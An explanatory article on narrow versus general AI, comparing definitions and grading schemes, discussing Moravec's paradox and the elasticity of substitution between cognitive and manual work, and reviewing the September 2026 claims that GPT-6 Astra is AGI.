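# Narrow and general AI, and whether cognitive ability without physical skill can transform the economy

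## Kinds of AI, kinds of task, and how tasks combine in production

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to machines that do work that otherwise takes human intelligence and to the branch of computing that builds them. Some AI systems do a single thing, such as playing chess. Others, such as chatbots, write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Researchers call a system that does a wide range of tasks at about human level or above *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), or general AI for short, but they disagree about which tasks it must be able to do.

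Much of the disagreement concerns AI's lack of a body. A chatbot takes in and puts out information, but a large part of any economy consists of other work, such as laying bricks, changing dressings, driving forklifts and calming angry customers. People therefore disagree about whether "general" fits a machine that can only think, and whether such a machine could change the economy as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Both disputes rest on a few concepts from computer science, philosophy and economics, and people use some of the terms in more than one sense.

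### Narrow and general

A *narrow* AI system does one task or a small, bounded set of tasks, however well it does them. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" caught on partly as a complaint about such systems. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* traces the term's popularity to the late 1990s and early 2000s, the period in which IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in the article that some researchers felt their colleagues had lost sight of the field's original goal, a broadly capable machine, and wanted a name for it. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, calls the term a pejorative for everyone else's research and points out that the "narrow" work on games later helped the whole field advance.

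An AI system's *strength* is how well it does a given task compared with people. Its *breadth* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given strength. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading AI systems on these two separate scales, calls them performance and generality.

Three familiar systems show that skill and breadth can occur separately. A pocket calculator multiplies long numbers faster and more reliably than any person but does nothing else, and Morris and colleagues do not count calculator software as AI. The chess program Stockfish beats every human player, yet it cannot write a sentence or add up a restaurant bill. In 2023, ChatGPT could attempt almost anything a user could type, but Morris and colleagues rated it, on most tasks, only level with an unskilled person or somewhat above. Language models have become far stronger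 since then, but the 2023 version is the better example because it was broad while still weak.

The definition of breadth refers to "a given strength", so whether a system counts as general depends on the standard chosen. Those same language models appear twice in the DeepMind grading. They count as general by the standard of an unskilled adult but narrow by that of the median skilled adult, which in 2023 they reached only on a few tasks such as short essays and simple code. Anyone who calls a system general should therefore state both the tasks and the standard.

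Narrow and general AI are the ends of a scale. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) divides this scale into six grades, from a system with no ability in any domain to one that can do every human cognitive task. It places AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, in the second-lowest grade. ChatGPT-3.5 is two grades higher because it worked across several domains, even though AlphaGo was much better at Go.

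Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, tried to measure capability and generality separately. They plot an agent's success rate against problem difficulty. Capability is the area under the curve, and generality depends on how abruptly the curve falls. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it is perfectly general, whatever that difficulty is. In their worked example, two agents have the same average score of 62.5%. One gets some marks on every test but fails all the problems of one type, even the easy ones. The other counts as more general because it solves the easy problems of every type and does worse on the hard ones.

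The measures of capability and generality often diverged when applied to people, animals and programs. On letter-series puzzles, for instance, one human subject was more general but less capable than the program used for comparison. This is decent support for treating the two as independent. But the study measures generality by how evenly an agent performs within a given battery of tests. An agent can perform very evenly on a small battery, so the measure doesn't show how many kinds of work it could do.

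### Weak and strong

The terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" come from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). In philosophy, *weak AI* is the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind, and *strong AI* is the view that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind and literally understands things. Many people use the terms differently, either for the two ends of the strength scale or as synonyms for narrow and general AI.

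Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program could answer no, although the story does not mention eating. Searle disputed the claim that the program therefore understood the story, using a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a rule book in English for matching some shapes with others. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out shapes that the people outside read as perfect answers, but he still understands no Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program does only what he does in the room, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

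Searle first considers the reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and would then contain the whole system but still not understand a word of Chinese. Defenders can respond that the man would now contain a second system that does understand, but Searle thinks this assumes what they need to prove.

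A machine's capability has little to do with whether it understands anything. Searle writes that his car and his adding machine understand nothing, since "they are not in that line of business". His adding machine still adds better than he does. Morris and colleagues leave strong AI in Searle's sense out of their definition of AGI because scientists have no agreed way to test for consciousness. A simpler reason to leave it out of questions about the economy is that a machine's contribution to production depends on what it does, and a payroll program can do the payroll without a mind.

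### Cognitive, physical and social tasks

A *cognitive task*, such as translating a contract or finding the error in a program, has information as its inputs and outputs, so it doesn't require a body. *Physical manipulation* means moving, gripping, assembling or repairing objects. *Social skill* is the ability to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, care for people and win their trust.

Occupations mix all of these kinds of task. For example, an electrician might visit a house where half the sockets are dead. Her cognitive work is to figure out from the owner's account which circuit has probably failed, check a wiring diagram, calculate whether the old cable can carry the load of a new oven, and fill in the certificate. Her physical work is to crawl under the floor, feel for the damaged section, pull new cable through a wall without tearing it, and tighten the terminals. She also has to persuade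 an anxious owner that the cheap repair would be unsafe, agree a price, and arrange with the plasterer who closes the wall and when.

These categories overlap. Morris and colleagues use "cognitive" to mean non-physical, so a negotiation by telephone counts as cognitive, just as algebra does. Helping a frightened patient out of bed is both social and physical. Even the electrician's diagnosis, which is a piece of reasoning, depends on readings that somebody has to take by putting a meter on the right wire.

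Economists who study automation mostly analyse tasks rather than whole jobs. Epoch AI, a research group that has modelled the automation of work done on computers, explains that this is because automation seldom eliminates an occupation all at once and more often adds to the tasks that a machine can do. An AI system that could do all of an electrician's calculations and paperwork would free several hours of her week, but she would still have to visit the house.

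### Moravec's paradox

Machines have progressed faster on some of these kinds of task than on others. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. *Moravec's paradox* is the generalisation that tasks people find hard are comparatively easy for machines, while tasks people find effortless are hard for machines. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, illustrates it with chess, which is easy for a machine to play even though picking up a piece is exceptionally difficult. Its other examples of difficult tasks include making a peanut butter sandwich, putting a key in a lock and turning socks inside out.

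Moravec explained the paradox by evolution. Animals have been evolving the ability to see and move for roughly a billion years, and people do both without thinking about it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people find it slow and hard. If he is right, how hard a task feels is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. The paradox has also affected how people define AGI. Mitchell tells Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

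The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes the paradox in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objecting that nobody has ever tested it. A test would rate a sample of tasks for difficulty to people and to machines, then look for an inverse relation. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which are mostly easy for one side and hard for the other. They pass over tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, like predicting stock prices. Leaving out those two groups would produce an apparent inverse relation whether or not a real one existed. As a counterexample, he cites recognising objects in pictures, which was a standard illustration of the paradox until deep learning (the training of large neural networks on many examples) suddenly improved performance around 2012 and 2013.

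Fortune (2025) reported from a conference that humanoid robots could do backflips while many still had trouble climbing stairs or grabbing a glass of water. Backflips are physical, so the division between easy and hard tasks does not neatly match the one between mental and physical tasks. Deepak Pathak, who heads the robotics company Skild AI, said at the same event that robots and computers do well at complex tasks in controlled environments. That fits Narayanan's point that the early reasoning programs succeeded in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, and failed outside them. A backflip on a flat floor is much the same every time, whereas staircases and glasses vary. Variety in the surroundings may explain as much about which tasks have been hard for machines as the age of the skill does. The paradox describes fairly well what has happened to grasping and walking so far, but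 the case of vision is a reason not to use it to predict how long they will stay hard.

### Remote work and economic transformation

*Remote work* is work that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection. It overlaps only partly with cognitive work. A sales call is social and can be remote, while the electrician's diagnosis is cognitive but can't be remote as long as someone has to hold the meter. The concept is useful because it comes with a rough test, which is whether a person at home with a laptop could do the task. The answer depends on how good the result has to be. During the pandemic of 2020 many doctors saw patients by video, and Epoch AI notes that the care may have been worse in ways that official statistics missed. Someone who counts a video consultation as the same task as an in-person visit will find more remote work in the economy than someone who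 does not.

*Economic transformation* means here a change in growth and work on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The standard comes from Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, which defines *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition comparable to those two or greater. Because that leaves much to judgement, Karnofsky adds a more detailed definition, which a system can meet in any of several ways:

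- It could do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than 50% of the world's wages.
- It could itself be the main driver of such a transition, for example as a technology of surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

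None of this requires general AI. Karnofsky's examples include systems that speed up particular areas of science and are limited elsewhere. AI that transforms the economy through science doesn't need a body either, though experiments require physical work and Karnofsky allows that human scientists might remain an important complement. The wage test is harder for a system without a body. Whether it could pass depends on how much of the world's pay goes to tasks that need no physical presence. The best-known estimate for the United States, a rich country with many offices, is about 46% of wages.

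The word "transformative" also causes confusion. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reports that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. People ordinarily use the word for much smaller changes than the definition requires. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), cite consulting firms that were already writing about AI transforming business. They judge that such effects, and even mass surveillance, fall far short of an industrial revolution.

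### How tasks combine: the elasticity of substitution

How much more could the economy produce if AI made cognitive work extremely cheap and plentiful while manual work stayed as scarce as before? Epoch AI compares two historical patterns. In many pre-industrial societies, agriculture made up most of the economy. Machines then multiplied what a farmer could grow, and farming now makes up between 1% and 2% of output in the United States. Textiles, by contrast, grew into a key part of the economy after British manufacturers brought in spinning machines and powered looms.

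The *elasticity of substitution* distinguishes the two cases. It measures how easily one input can replace another in production, and is defined as the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements and the scarce one limits output. If it is above 1, producers can use more of the plentiful one instead. At zero they cannot substitute at all, as with left and right shoes.

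Economists often build this number into a formula for total output. Call the quantity of remote work R and the quantity of all other work N. Output Y is then

Y = [aR^r + (1−a)N^r]^(1/r), with elasticity = 1/(1−r).

Here a, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of remote work in production, and r sets how readily the two inputs replace each other. (A further multiplier for the general level of technology drops out of comparisons that hold technology fixed.)

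An example shows how much the result depends on the elasticity. Suppose the weights are equal (a = 0.5) and R and N both start at 1, so Y is also 1. AI then multiplies R by 100, while N does not change.

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1. The bracket becomes 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.505, and raising it to the power −1 gives an output of 1.98. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5. The square root of 100 is 10, so the bracket becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5, and squaring it gives an output of 30.25. With an elasticity of 1, r is zero and the formula would require dividing by zero, but as r approaches zero, output approaches R^a × N^(1−a), which here is the square root of 100, or 10.

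| Elasticity | r | Output if R rises 10-fold | Output if R rises 100-fold | Output if R rises 1,000-fold | Share of income going to R at 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 1% |
| 1 | 0 (limit) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30.25 | 266 | 91% |

In the top row, output approaches 2 but never passes it, however much remote work the machines supply, because the other half of production limits it. The last column assumes that each input earns what an extra unit of it adds to output, and it reproduces the two historical patterns. At an elasticity of 0.5, remote work follows the pattern of farming and becomes so abundant that almost all income goes to the work that is still scarce. At an elasticity of 2, it follows the pattern of textiles and grows to make up most of the economy.

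The ceiling in the top row can rise if the scarce work has a smaller weight or if more of it is done. More may be done because people whom machines displace from remote jobs may take up manual ones. If R and N start as equal numbers of workers and half of the displaced workers move to manual jobs, N rises from 1 to 1.5 and the ceiling rises from 2 to 3.

For a single job the elasticity can be close to zero. Doing a hundred times as many load calculations will not install one more metre of cable. Pulling cable is then a *bottleneck task*, or "weak link", which production cannot do without and which limits total output until someone automates it. Substitution is usually easier across a whole *production chain*, meaning all the steps from raw material and design to a working product in use. Better design might reduce the cable a house needs or allow wiring to arrive from the factory in finished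 sections, and better diagnosis might save half of the visits. The elasticity for an economy combines all such possibilities, including untried ones, in one figure. The formula also assumes that this figure stays the same however much the mix of cognitive and physical work changes, so an estimate from years when the two grew roughly together is applied to an economy with a hundred times as much of one of them.

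## The view that general AI is defined by cognitive ability

Most researchers who have defined general AI count only cognitive tasks. In their view, a machine that reasoned, planned, learned, wrote and conversed as well as people do would be a general AI even if it could not lift a cup. They treat physical skill as a separate ability that engineers can add or leave out.

### Where the view comes from

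The earliest known use of the term left it unclear whether a general AI needs a body. Morris and colleagues trace it to a 1997 article on military technologies, in which Mark Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain and can be used in almost any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. Those operations involve physical work, but Gubrud required only that the machine replace the intelligence.

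Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Under the book's definition, a system must have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and be able to solve complex problems in a variety of contexts and learn to solve problems unknown when it was built. Morris and colleagues summarise Legg and Goertzel's idea as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. They add that this does not specify which tasks or which people.

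### The case for leaving out the body

People already separate general intelligence from physical ability when they judge one another. A physicist who loses the use of her limbs can still do physics, learn Portuguese and run a household by giving instructions, so nobody would say her intelligence had become narrower.

An AI system's body is also easier to replace than its program. The same program could plan a repair for a robot arm, a drone or a human technician to carry out. If the definition of general AI included carrying out the repair, fitting a better gripper would raise the system's rating even though the program had learned nothing.

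Many of the effects that make people care about general AI don't require physical skill. Writing software, proposing a drug, breaking into a network and persuading a voter can all be done through a computer. OpenAI placed its model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. As Fried explains in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), this means that the model can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Regulators who waited for such systems to gain physical skills before treating them as general would be late in responding to these effects.

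Language may explain how a machine without a body can gain such broad abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider capacity. To predict the next word of a text, a model needs some knowledge of the text's subject. Human abilities depend less on language, since someone who loses the use of words through brain damage may still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things they had not been directly trained to do. Morris and colleagues reply that AGI requires strong performance as well as breadth, so a model whose code or arithmetic is unreliable does not yet qualify.

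### The DeepMind levels

Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions of general AI and proposed six principles for a good definition. It should concern what a system can do, regardless of how it works, and should cover both strength and breadth. It should include cognitive and *metacognitive* tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but should not require physical ones. It should depend on what a system could do, even if laws or ethical concerns keep the system out of use. The tests should resemble tasks that people value in real life. Finally, the definition should set out a series of levels instead of a single threshold.

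The resulting table has six levels of strength and two columns for breadth. The examples date from 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
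| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; it would be "artificial superintelligence" |

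From level 2 upwards, AI systems are compared with adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, that means only people who are literate and fluent in English. A Competent AGI would therefore translate at least as well as the median translator, program at least as well as the median programmer, and do similarly in most other cognitive fields, which no single person can do.

A system's rating is the minimum level it reaches on most tasks. A model might program better than 99% of programmers and translate better than 95% of translators, but if it does most other cognitive tasks only as well as an unskilled adult, it is rated an Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expect it to be very high but below 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. They don't propose a test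 either, but they would like a "living" benchmark to which testers keep adding tasks. They point out that anyone can refute a claimed level by finding things that people can typically do and the system can't.

Morris and colleagues give only brief reasons for not requiring physical tasks. Most earlier definitions leave such tasks out, and machines' physical abilities seem to lag behind their other abilities. One exception among the earlier definitions is Gary Marcus's test of cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which needs a body. Morris and colleagues accept that a system might need a body to acquire the knowledge of the world that some cognitive tasks require. Robots would then be part of the route to AGI without being part of its definition. They also accept that the ability to do physical tasks makes a system more general.

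The lag in physical ability is a weak reason to define general AI by cognitive ability alone. It shows that a definition including physical work would be harder to satisfy, which has no bearing on whether "general" should include it. The arguments from the paralysed physicist and the exchangeable gripper are better. The concession that physical ability adds breadth doesn't affect the grading, because the table has one column for all general systems, so a chatbot would get the same grade as an equally clever machine that could also rewire a house.

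### Breadth by degrees

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise a wider objection to that column. Breadth comes in degrees, they argue, and anyone who wants to forecast a system's effects needs to know how general it is. Morris and colleagues would hardly deny this, since they discuss at length how many tasks should count, but their table sorts systems into only two groups. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's six-grade scale, on which AlphaGo ranks below ChatGPT-3.5, makes finer distinctions:

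- G.0: the system can do no task in any domain.
- G.1: it masters one task, such as a single game, and can't transfer the skill even to closely related ones.
- G.2: it masters a family of related tasks, such as board games.
- G.3: it works across several domains that call on different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
- G.4: it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
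- G.5: it can do every human cognitive task.

A Waymo self-driving car gets a grade of G.2 because driving and navigation involve a bundle of related tasks. The middle grades are coarse. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that could operate a web browser, shares G.3 with ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat. The grades also don't measure how well a system has to do the tasks in a domain, so they need to be used with a strength scale like DeepMind's.

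The top two grades count only cognitive domains, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also define general AI by cognitive ability. But they separately rate a system's *efficacy*, which depends on how much it can change its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that people have to turn the system's output into action. The Waymo car scores higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on efficacy and lower on generality. Reporting both ratings is a sensible way to leave physical ability out of the definition of "general" while still taking it into account. Efficacy measures impact, though, and a driverless lorry could have a great deal of impact without being able to do any other manual job.

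### Scoring an AI against a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, supply the test that the DeepMind levels lack. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests. They give each ability ten percentage points and divide it into narrower ones with their own test questions. General knowledge, for instance, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at two points each. Anyone can give the tests by hand, and a score of 100% means AGI.

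| Ability (10 points each) | Example of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a connected text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry, probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Inferring an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
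| Working memory | Updating a short list after a series of changes | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Applying a user's corrections consistently over time | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Seeing what is missing from an object | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Keeping a musical beat | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reaction time | 3 | 3 |
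| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Because each ability has equal weight, a system cannot get a high score by excelling at only one. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but lost ten points because it could not retain new information over time.

These scores are out of date, but as of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written a few months before Astra's release, Benjamin Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also suspected that a perfect score would not be enough, because some missing abilities will be hard to test.

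Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and the sense of touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". (An actuator is a part that produces movement, such as a motor.) This is the gripper argument again, and it works better for strength, reach and battery life than for skill. A person with healthy hands who can't tie a knot lacks something that the brain would have to learn, so dexterity belongs at least partly to the mind. Their test battery also includes some movement, since the speed section involves moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately. Burnell and colleagues go further and count producing movement as part of cognition. Their framework, a successor to the DeepMind levels with Legg and Morris among its authors, has its own list of ten cognitive faculties, and one of them, "generation", covers the production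 of speech, text, computer actions and motor movements. So even people who define general AI by cognitive ability haven't settled what counts as cognition.

The score does not directly predict automation either. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their target as "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". A well-educated adult knows some chemistry and can write a clear letter but can't run a refinery or draft a merger agreement. A system that scores 100% could have the same limits, because the tests cover basic abilities instead of specialised know-how with a market value. The standard is lower in this respect than DeepMind's Competent level, which compares the system with practitioners in each field. The score also does not show how fast firms would adopt the system.

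Burnell and colleagues would compare an AI system with a representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, and draw a profile showing what share of the sample it beats on each of ten faculties. They say a system that passed the median on all ten would be "likely to perform well in many real-world contexts", but they also concede that anyone who wants to predict economic effects should test systems on complete pieces of real work. The profiles also need better tests. When DeepMind announced the framework in March 2026, Burnell and Kelly's *Measuring progress toward AGI* named learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions (such as planning) and social cognition as the abilities with the largest gaps in testing.

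### "Most economically valuable work"

OpenAI's 2018 charter instead uses an economic standard, describing AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". This wording does not exclude manual work, and it is natural to count bricklaying, nursing and cooking, since employers pay for them.

Whether a system without a body meets the charter's definition, read literally, depends on how much of the economy it can reach. The best-known estimate is that remote work earns about 46% of American wages. If that is right, a system that outperformed people at all remote work and could do nothing else would fall just short of "most". To meet the definition, it would also have to do some work that requires physical presence, though not much in a rich country. The shortfall would presumably be larger in countries with more farming and fewer offices. If the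 American estimate were slightly higher, the same system would qualify without any physical ability.

Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant its charter to include manual work, because the company closed its robotics research division in 2021. But the closure is poor evidence of what the charter means, since a company can expect others to build the robots or return to robotics later. Morris and colleagues place the charter's threshold at their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile on most cognitive tasks. This makes sense only if the threshold concerns cognitive work, because no level in their table would match a threshold that included manual work.

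Value is also an awkward measure. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance researcher at the University of Sydney, told Information Age in September 2026 that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. AI can also change what counts. If AI made office work as cheap as machines made food, that work might shrink to a small share of all pay, as farming did. A system that had narrowly met OpenAI's definition might then no longer meet it, even though the system had not become any worse. The definition therefore needs to specify the date of the prices used to measure value.

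### The claims of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, its president, told reporters that people might look back on the model as the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) notes that the company did not officially call Astra AGI. When asked for a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The term had once had legal force in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, but no longer did.

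Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", without defining the term. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he had made the same claim in March, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, and had dismissed AGI as a senseless milestone on an earnings call in August. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so neither man is a neutral judge, though that doesn't make them wrong.

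OpenAI's examples of Astra's work include laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city, modelling an animated car transmission and drafting a tax return. The model also helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that earlier frontier models scored about 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, while Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' own software around it and 99.9% with OpenAI's, which improved its memory. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, said publicly that it was not claiming Astra to be AGI. All of these tasks are done on a computer, and someone else would have to build the transmission that Astra modelled.

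Whether such a model is a general AI depends on the definition:

- **Agüera y Arcas and Norvig.** Astra qualifies easily, but so did the chatbots of 2023.
- **Goertzel's book.** Astra has a fair claim. It solves complex problems in many contexts, and on ARC-AGI-3 it wrote its own software libraries in the middle of play to deal with games it had not met. Goertzel himself was unconvinced. He told Musser that Astra did nothing he couldn't do on his own, only faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.
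- **Morris and colleagues.** Without their benchmark, any grade is a judgement. Astra's results in programming, science and professional work suggest at least the Competent level across a wide range of tasks. The doubt concerns learning, which they treat as a prerequisite. Forrester notes that what Astra learns during a session is lost when the session ends, and a person who started each job without the lessons of the last one would struggle to match the median professional in many fields.
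- **Kasirzadeh and Gabriel.** Astra is at least a G.3 and plausibly a G.4. The same gap in learning keeps it from G.5.
- **Hendrycks and colleagues.** There is no published score. A system with full marks everywhere except long-term memory storage, and none there, would get 90%, which is still not AGI.
- **OpenAI's charter.** Astra does not qualify if manual work counts. If only remote work counts, the claim is more plausible, but OpenAI would have to show that Astra outperforms people at most such jobs from start to finish, and a list of tasks does not show that.

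Forrester, a consultancy, based its verdict of "barely competent" AGI on criteria it had published in 2025. To reach the first stage, a system must carry out related tasks over several days, spot gaps in its own knowledge and refine its actions, but it need only do so within a specific domain and under close supervision. Most of the definitions above would class a system confined to one domain as narrow AI. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, by contrast, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right that people will find such gaps, but only the strictest definitions, such as G.5, rule them out.

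Todd had concluded before the release that no model met the DeepMind, Hendrycks or OpenAI definition. The gaps he listed included simple web navigation, projects lasting more than a couple of days, dealing with people who try to cheat, learning from experience over more than about a week and, in brackets, making a sandwich. Brockman said that Astra navigates web pages often at superhuman speed, so at least one of these gaps seems to have closed within months.

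### Qualifying without being able to do the work

The sandwich example illustrates the main weakness of the cognitive view. A system can qualify as a general AI, even at DeepMind's Exceptional level, and be unable to do much of the work people are paid to do. For example, it could diagnose an electrical fault and do the paperwork better than 99% of electricians but be unable to make the repair that restores power to the house.

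Leaving out physical ability is reasonable if the aim is to measure cognition, and Hendrycks and colleagues state this limit openly. It becomes a problem when people draw economic conclusions from a cognitive grade, as Morris and colleagues do. They write that the Competent level "may precipitate rapid societal change", and they associate the Expert level with job displacement as machine intelligence replaces human labour in more and more industries. That may well happen in software, law and accounting, but the definition doesn't imply it for construction or elder care, because a system can reach either level without any physical ability.

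Predicting that an AI will transform the economy because of its cognitive ability requires a further claim about how production works. Abundant cognitive work might make up for scarce manual work, or people might do the manual work under a machine's direction. Some researchers argue that an AI able to do all remote work would soon be able to do manual work as well. Any of these claims could be true, but they need evidence other than tests of cognitive ability.

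## The view that general AI must also act in the physical world

Some researchers think a system limited to cognitive tasks, such as diagnosing a fault without repairing it, can do too little of what people do to be called general. In their view, a good test of general AI has to involve moving and handling things.

### How the physical part dropped out

Early predictions about AI mixed mental, manual and social abilities. In 1970, according to Scientific American, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines to soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight".

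Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition of AGI also referred to physical settings. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes its requirement that the systems be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

The definition comes from a paper about arms races, Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud feared that once AI or molecular machines could run military production by themselves, a country could enlarge its arsenal quickly and cheaply, and roughly equal rivals would each fear starting second. He also expected wage labour to disappear as a basis of the world economy. Thinking alone can't bring about any of this, but his scenario included molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that build products from the molecules up and could do much of the manufacturing. That may be why he could define general AI by its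 intelligence and still expect it to build up arsenals.

Shane Legg later coined the term AGI independently, so the definitions that followed were not derived from one that included factories. METR's working definition covers the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last for months. Its briefing mentions robots that can do virtually all physical tasks only as something AGI might lead to.

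### Tests that need a body

In Alan Turing's test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, reports the complaint that the test is too concerned with language and has no grounding in the physical world. Several proposed replacements are grounded in the physical world.

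Nils Nilsson's *employment test* of 2005 is the broadest. As Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* explains, AI programs pass if they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the share of those jobs they can do measures their progress. Nilsson wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than a separate machine for each job. Without that condition, a collection of combine harvesters, cash machines and welding robots would score well, though none of them is general.

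In the *coffee test*, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a cup of coffee. It must find the kitchen, work out how to use an unfamiliar coffee maker, search the cupboards for coffee and filters, and fill the tank without spilling. A chatbot can write out these steps, but carrying them out in a home that nobody has prepared is difficult. Foresight Institute calls the coffee test a special case of Nilsson's test, though it covers only a small part of it. A robot that had practised in ten thousand kitchens might pass the coffee test and still be unable to change a bed.

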